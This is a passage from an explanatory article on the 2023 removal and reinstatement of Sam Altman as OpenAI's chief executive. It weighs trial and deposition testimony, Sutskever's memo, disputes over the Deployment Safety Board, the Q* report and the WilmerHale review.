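Sutskever testified that the executives told the directors OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that this was inconsistent with the mission. Toner answered that it was consistent, though he recalled her wording as even more direct. He said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that at the time his answer was "definitely" no.

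Toner had explained the remark in an interview with *The Wall Street Journal* in December 2023, long before Sutskever's deposition. The Decoder's *The reason for firing Sam Altman was "to strengthen OpenAI"* reports her saying that she had been responding to "intimidation tactics" by an OpenAI lawyer, who had argued that the directors would breach their legal duties if the company fell apart. Her remark was a correct reply, because the directors' duty was to the mission and not to the company's survival. To employees who read it without the lawyer's argument, it must have sounded as though she didn't mind whether OpenAI survived.

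People signed the letter for various reasons. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury in 2026 that she signed because she feared that without Altman the staff would end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. She understood his return to be the best way for OpenAI "to not disintegrate", according to a courtroom report carried by SarkariForms. Her testimony is a reason for caution about reading the letter as a vote of confidence in Altman, since she wanted him back for much the same reason that the directors had wanted him gone. Other signers admired him, wanted to sell their shares, or both.

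Toner explained the near-unanimity in 2024 by saying that the staff may have been presented with a choice between Altman's return and the company's destruction (Entrepreneur). She also said that many employees feared retaliation if they didn't support him. Some probably did, since signing was public and nearly all their colleagues had signed. But the directors had offered the staff no better choice. The letter is strong evidence that the signers wanted OpenAI to survive, but they hadn't seen the Sutskever memos, so it is weak evidence about whether Altman had been honest with the board.

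### Why Sutskever and Murati changed sides

Sutskever signed the letter, although it called for his own resignation from the board, and apologised publicly for his part in the removal. He had badly misjudged the staff, and said in his deposition that he had "not expected them to feel strongly either way" about Altman's departure.

According to CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026), he testified at the trial that he had signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed. Slashdot's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Testifies In OpenAI Trial*, drawing on CNBC, links the same fear to his earlier decision to raise concerns about Altman. Both reports may be right, since he could have thought Altman was slowly ruining OpenAI and then concluded, three days after the vote, that removing him would destroy it within days.

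Money is the obvious alternative explanation. Sutskever owned a large stake, which he valued at about $7 billion in 2026, and it would have been worth far less if everyone had left. When asked, he said he had not worried about his equity on the Saturday after the removal. His lawyer wouldn't let him say what it had been worth. Nothing on record contradicts him, but with so much money at stake, he could have had mixed motives without noticing.

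Murati's change of side was smaller than Sutskever's, since she had not voted for the removal. As interim chief executive, she led the executives who were warning the directors that OpenAI would not survive without Altman. When Altman texted her during the crisis to ask whether things were "directionally good or bad", she replied, "Sam this is very bad." Like Sutskever, she seems to have backed his return because she thought the company was about to collapse.

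Neither Sutskever nor Murati withdrew their complaints, and both repeated the main ones under oath. Sutskever did say that he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", since much of what he wrote had come to him through Murati. Their change of side is therefore much better evidence of how the removal was affecting OpenAI than of whether Altman had misled people.

### Altman's defence

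Altman testified on 12 May 2026. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, opened his cross-examination by asking, "Are you completely trustworthy?" Altman answered, "I believe so" (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, 2026). Molo cited seven former OpenAI officials who had called him untrustworthy, and asked whether he had misled people in business. DW reports that Altman first said he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson", and that when Molo told him this wasn't the question and asked again, he said, "I do not think so."

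Altman called the removal an "incredible betrayal" and criticised how the board had carried it out. He blamed "misunderstandings" rather than any intent to deceive, which is consistent with the conflict avoidance he had described to *The New Yorker*. Someone who hates to disappoint people may agree vaguely with each of them, leaving them with different ideas of what he has promised. When they compare notes, he appears to have lied to at least one of them.

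That account plausibly explains many of the complaints about his management. It is less convincing for things he never told the directors, such as his ownership of the Startup Fund, because there was no conversation to misunderstand. Avoiding conflict also doesn't explain why he would have attributed to McCauley an opinion she denies voicing.

### The terms of the return

Altman had at first insisted that every director who voted to remove him should resign. Bloomberg reported that his side also wanted the board to clear him of wrongdoing. Under the agreement that OpenAI announced late on 21 November, he returned as chief executive but agreed instead to an investigation into his conduct. Brockman also returned, and neither man got a board seat. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, but D'Angelo stayed. Taylor became chairman, and Larry Summers, a former U.S. Treasury secretary, took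 the third seat.

Altman discussed possible new directors with Microsoft as he negotiated. In texts that GeekWire published after the court released an unredacted version, Scott gave a "strong strong no" to Diane Greene, who used to run Google's cloud business. Nadella admitted in court that he had objected to Greene and to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. Smith thought Summers was too risky because he was "so mercurial". Altman replied that he would accept Summers, writing "it's bullshit but i want to save this".

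Musk's lawyers presented these texts as proof that Microsoft was choosing the directors of a charity in which it had no formal say. Nadella testified that the board could have ignored his suggestions and that Altman had started the discussion. The board did accept Summers despite Smith's doubts. But after his removal, Altman was consulting Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, about who should supervise him, and Microsoft was ruling people out for its own commercial reasons. Asked why none of his suggestions had a background in AI safety, Nadella said he hadn't thought safety was the problem. He wanted a board mature enough "to make sure that OpenAI doesn't blow up".

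Meyer (2023) headlined his article *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft*. The outcome was less favorable to Altman, who had lost his board seat and faced an inquiry. He rejoined the board in March 2024, after WilmerHale completed the inquiry. Three new directors joined with him, including Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, whom Nadella had suggested in the texts.

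### Who can remove the chief executive now

OpenAI restructured in October 2025. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds a minority stake in a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Microsoft holds about 27% of the company. The foundation appoints and can replace the company's directors, who can dismiss the chief executive.

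The foundation's board and the company's board have nearly the same members. As of May 2026 the foundation had eight directors: Taylor, D'Angelo, Desmond-Hellmann, Altman, the retired general Paul Nakasone, the investor Adebayo Ogunlesi, the former Sony executive Nicole Seligman and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. All except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Kolter chairs the foundation's safety committee, so the director with the most responsibility for safety has no vote when the company's board decides on its chief executive.

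If dismissing Altman takes a simple majority of the company's seven directors, four of the other six could do it. Of those six, only D'Angelo voted to remove him in 2023.

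## Disputed points: AI safety, the evidence and the board's procedure

### Safety or honesty

Two people who spoke for OpenAI in the days after Altman's removal denied that the directors had removed him for developing AI too fast. Many people assumed this in November 2023. It was a natural guess because Sutskever jointly led OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligence, Toner had just praised a competitor for its caution, and Altman had announced a batch of new products eleven days before the removal.

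In a leaked memo to staff on Saturday 18 November, Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, wrote that the decision was not a response to "malfeasance or anything related to our financial, business, safety, or security/privacy practices". He called it a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board. Two days later Shear, the new interim chief executive, wrote on X that the board had not removed Altman over "any specific disagreement on safety". He added that he wouldn't have taken the job without the board's support for selling OpenAI's models. Neither man had taken part in the decision. Lightcap had spent a day able to question the directors, and Shear had started the job only hours earlier. Both had customers and employees to reassure.

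OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the removal. According to the summary that OpenAI published on 8 March 2024, the firm found that the decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security", or out of concerns about the pace of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors and customers. It attributed the removal to a loss of trust between the directors and Altman. Murati likewise called her own complaints entirely managerial. Even Toner testified that ChatGPT's safety had not been the board's main worry, according to Slashdot's *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court*.

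Yet in her podcast interview of May 2024, Toner said that Altman had several times given the directors "inaccurate information about the small number of formal safety processes" at OpenAI, so they could hardly know how well those processes were working. A director can think a product safe enough and still be alarmed to learn that the chief executive misreported whether anyone had checked it. Directors who dismissed a chief executive for this would be acting on his dishonesty, but their decision would also have something to do with safety, even if the product turned out to be safe.

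WilmerHale's finding is consistent with this, because false statements about safety checks can destroy trust as easily as any others. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who oversaw the review as directors, went further in *The Economist* in May 2024, writing that it had rejected the idea that "any kind of AI safety concern" made it necessary to replace Altman. Their statement conflates the finding that the old board had not acted out of worry about product safety with the finding that Altman's conduct had not made removal mandatory. Both findings could be true whether or not he misreported safety checks.

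There is much less evidence that the directors wanted OpenAI to slow down. The best evidence is their choice of Shear, who had written in September that if AI development was moving at a speed of 10, it should aim for 1 or 2. But the directors had reportedly approached Nat Friedman and Alexandr Wang first, and neither was known for wanting a slowdown. Three of the six reasons that McCauley confirmed under oath concerned safety reviews, and none was a complaint about speed.

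McCauley's testimony also suggests why the directors thought the matter urgent. Piedmont Exedra reports that she described growing doubts about whether the nonprofit board was exercising meaningful oversight of the for-profit business, at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". On that view, the directors' inability to believe their chief executive would matter far more once the models were stronger.

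### The Q* report

On 22 November 2023 Reuters reported that several OpenAI researchers had written to the board, before the removal, about a discovery they feared could threaten humanity. Reuters connected the letter with a project called Q* (pronounced "Q star"). The system could solve some mathematical problems at about the level of a primary-school pupil when given a great deal of computing power. Some researchers took this as a sign that it could reason, because such problems have only one right answer.

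The story spread quickly, partly because Altman had told the summit in San Francisco the day before his removal that he had been in the room for a major advance "just in the last couple weeks". The story also gave a name to the advance for people who already suspected the board had seen something frightening.

Reuters claimed less than most retellings do. Its two unnamed sources called the letter one factor in a longer list of grievances, and Reuters had not seen the letter. *The Verge* reported the same day, also from an unnamed source, that the board had never received such a letter and that research progress had played no part in the decision.

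Q* was a real project, but it probably had little or nothing to do with Altman's removal. Altman called the story an "unfortunate leak" a week later, and the work led to o1, a model that OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering and released in September 2024. The researchers may well have been right, then, that Q* was important. But Toner has denied that a technical advance prompted the removal. Sutskever, who as chief scientist was better placed than any other director to be alarmed by one, wrote his memo about lying and mismanagement, and he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year.

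### GPT-4 Turbo and the Deployment Safety Board

Most of the argument about safety checks concerns the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), which OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft. In October 2023, OpenAI said the DSB had to approve any model above a certain capability level before either company released it. GPT-4 Turbo, which Altman announced the following month, was a cheaper and faster version of GPT-4, so an executive could reasonably have wondered whether it needed its own review.

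Murati testified that Altman told her OpenAI's legal team had cleared the model to skip the DSB. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury...*, reports that when a lawyer asked whether she believed he had been telling the truth, she answered "no". According to AI Directory, Jason Kwon, a senior executive and former OpenAI general counsel, gave her an account that did not match Altman's, and she sent the model through the DSB anyway.

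Sutskever devoted a section of his memo to the episode, titled "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy asked him at his deposition how he knew about it. He said all the screenshots in the section had come from Murati. He had not spoken to Kwon and wasn't sure what Kwon's title had been. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB, or whether Altman had wanted it to. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," he said of Altman's position. "But back then, I thought I knew it."

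That admission did more damage to the memo than to the accusation. Altman lied only if he told Murati that the legal team had cleared the model when he knew it hadn't. Murati heard Altman's statement herself, so her sworn testimony provides the firsthand account of it that Sutskever couldn't. She now runs a competing AI company, which gives her some reason to think ill of Altman, but she also wanted him to stay in 2023.

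Whether the statement was false depends on what Kwon or his colleagues had told Altman. Keach Hagey reported in *The Wall Street Journal* in March 2025 that Murati checked with OpenAI's top lawyer, who told her he had said no such thing. If so, the statement was probably false. It is harder to show that Altman knew it was false. He denies trying to deceive the board, and he might have mistaken a tentative remark for a decision or heard it from another lawyer.

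The model seems to have had its review eventually, so the episode did no obvious harm. Murati prevented any by deciding to check, but a safety process that works only when executives double-check what the chief executive tells them is unreliable.

Hagey's article also described two earlier disputes over DSB approval. In the winter of 2022, as the board considered three somewhat controversial additions to GPT-4, Altman told the directors that the DSB had approved all three. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the DSB had approved only one. At about the same time, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without the DSB's approval. Neither Altman nor Brockman mentioned the test during a six-hour board meeting, and the independent directors learned of it only when an employee stopped one of them in a corridor afterwards.

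Microsoft at first denied the Indian test when *The New York Times* asked about it in June 2024, but then confirmed that it had included some results from an early version of the model in its search engine, Bing, before the DSB had reviewed the work. The DSB later approved it. Microsoft committed the breach, and the complaint against Altman is that, if he knew about it, he did not disclose it.

The three additions to GPT-4 support the directors' case better than GPT-4 Turbo does. Altman was speaking to the board itself, and Toner checked his statement against records instead of relying on a colleague's memory. He could still have been repeating what his staff had told him. But directors who don't work at a company have to rely on assurances like this one, and by Hagey's account it was wrong about two of the three additions.

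### One witness behind many examples

Much of the rest of the Altman memo, like its section on the DSB, relied on second-hand claims that Sutskever hadn't checked. The claim that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out came from Murati, who was relating a conversation with Lightcap. Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. He also wrote, again on Murati's word, that the payments company Stripe had "essentially fired" Brockman, and he didn't ask Brockman. When Eddy asked why not, he replied, "It didn't occur to me." He had fully believed what Murati told him. By 2025 he thought second-hand knowledge could be useful but was "an invitation for further investigation".

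The number of sources matters because the directors' case depended on many small complaints adding up. Sutskever said he had wanted to "paint a picture from a large number of small pieces of evidence". Twenty small complaints from twenty people make a strong case even if a few are mistaken. The case is much weaker if most of them come from one person, since that person's misunderstanding or grudge could affect them all. A director who read 52 pages of screenshots could easily have overestimated how many people were accusing Altman.

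But the directors also had evidence beyond the memo, which they had obtained without Murati. Toner had checked the GPT-4 approvals. D'Angelo had found out about the Startup Fund by asking. McCauley knew she had never called for Toner to leave the board, whatever Altman had told Sutskever.

The dispute over McCauley's opinion closely resembles the one over GPT-4 Turbo. In each, Altman allegedly won someone over by citing the view of an absent person, who later denied holding it. Toner told the court that the directors worried he was "inserting words into other people's mouths" to get people to do what he wanted, Slashdot reports. One account came from Murati and the other from Sutskever. Two such incidents within a few weeks or months, both of which suited Altman, are harder to excuse as misunderstandings than one would be, and they seem to be the best evidence that he deceived people deliberately.

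### The WilmerHale review

WilmerHale was in a position to settle much of this dispute. A special committee of the new board, which Taylor and Summers chaired, hired the firm on 8 December 2023. Over three months its lawyers conducted dozens of interviews, including with former directors and OpenAI executives, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents.

According to OpenAI's summary, WilmerHale concluded that the announcement of 17 November had accurately described the old board's decision and its reasons. It found that the directors had believed removing Altman would ease the company's management problems, and had not expected it to destabilise OpenAI. The firm also found that they had acted within their "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". They had acted on "an abridged timeframe", without warning the people most affected, holding a full inquiry or letting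 Altman answer their concerns.

OpenAI's new directors treated this last finding as support for Altman and unanimously declared him and Brockman the right leaders for the company. The support is rather weak, because little short of a crime obliges a board to dismiss its chief executive, and boards properly dismiss people for much less. WilmerHale could have believed all of the old board's accusations and still concluded that the board did not have to remove him.

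Outsiders cannot tell whether it believed them, because OpenAI published only a few paragraphs about the review. Those paragraphs contain no finding on the DSB, the Startup Fund, the launch of ChatGPT or what Altman told Sutskever about McCauley. Shear had promised in November that an independent investigator would produce "a full report", and critics have complained ever since that the public never got one. A company may have good reasons to keep such a report private, such as protecting witnesses and avoiding lawsuits. But OpenAI relied on the review to clear Altman publicly, and the public could not check it.

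On the day the summary came out, Toner and McCauley said in a statement that they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable". They did not dispute any particular finding, and the summary contained almost none that were specific enough to dispute.

Critics also questioned the committee's independence. Altman had accepted Summers while negotiating his return, so he had a say in who would oversee the inquiry into his own conduct. The old directors also had a say. Taylor and Summers wrote in *The Economist* that the previous board, including Toner and McCauley, had asked them to serve, and that their first step was to commission the review. Still, they had joined as part of the agreement that brought Altman back, and a finding that he should go would have reopened the crisis they had come to end. That is a reason to want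 to see the evidence, though it doesn't mean they steered WilmerHale.

In the same article, Taylor and Summers rejected Toner's and McCauley's claims about OpenAI. They reported that in six months of almost daily contact they had found Altman "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues". They were well placed to judge how candid he was with them. But a chief executive who has just lost his job for a lack of candour has a strong reason to be candid with the next board, so their experience in 2024 is weak evidence of how he had treated the previous one.

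The new board tightened OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline. Both changes address complaints from the autumn of 2023 about Altman's undisclosed ownership of the Startup Fund and employees' fear of retaliation, though OpenAI presented them as general improvements.

### Haste, secrecy and silence

Sutskever came to agree with part of WilmerHale's criticism. "One thing I can say is that the process was rushed," he told Eddy, and he blamed this on the board's inexperience "in board matters". Eddy was plainly trying to portray Toner and McCauley as remote from the company, asking where they lived and how often they came to the office. Sutskever said he had not often dealt with either in 2023 before the discussions about Altman. But his view that the process was rushed carries weight, because he had wanted the removal more than anyone.

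The directors hurried because the plan would fail if any one of the four wavered, and because they expected Altman to fight. Toner said in 2024 that he would "pull out all the stops" to undermine the board as soon as he had any inkling of their plans. To keep him from finding out, they told almost nobody except their lawyers. Sutskever had kept his memo from Altman out of much the same fear.

As for giving Altman a hearing, Toner thought the directors had already heard him many times. In remarks quoted by Fortune, she said he could always produce "some kind of innocuous-sounding explanation", and after years of this the four of them no longer believed him. Their distrust is understandable, but people who have stopped listening reason the same way, and some of his explanations might have been true.

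Secrecy also limited how well the directors could check their evidence. If they had asked Kwon about the GPT-4 Turbo story, they would have learned in a few minutes whether it was true, but he might have told Altman. It would have been less risky for Toner to ask for DSB paperwork, as she had done before without starting a crisis. The directors could also have put Altman on leave while a law firm investigated. That would have answered WilmerHale's main objections, but it would have given him weeks to rally staff and investors, and he needed only five days. The directors were right about how hard he would fight, which makes it stranger that they prepared so little for it.

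The board had no willing successor, since Murati wanted Altman to stay. Khaleej Times reports that she testified that OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that she had pressed board members for a fuller justification. It was also unclear what sort of leader the board hoped to find. Sutskever said in his deposition that the person who ends up in charge of AGI will most likely be very good at power, and that the choice will be like choosing "between different politicians".

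The directors' silence after the vote is the hardest thing to defend. Secrecy had protected the plan from Altman, but he knew by the afternoon of 17 November, and from then on their silence mainly helped him. According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley testified that she and her colleagues heard reports of Altman and Brockman telephoning employees to tell them, "There's been an evil coup". Whether or not those reports were accurate, employees who heard such a story had no account from the board to weigh against it.

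Hagey reported that the directors stayed silent partly because they felt they couldn't reveal that some of their most detailed evidence had come from Murati. They were protecting her while she pressed them to explain themselves. That was decent of them, and it may explain why they never published the screenshots, but not why they gave no examples at all. D'Angelo had uncovered the Startup Fund and Toner the missing GPT-4 approvals, and the directors could have told the staff about both without exposing anyone but themselves.
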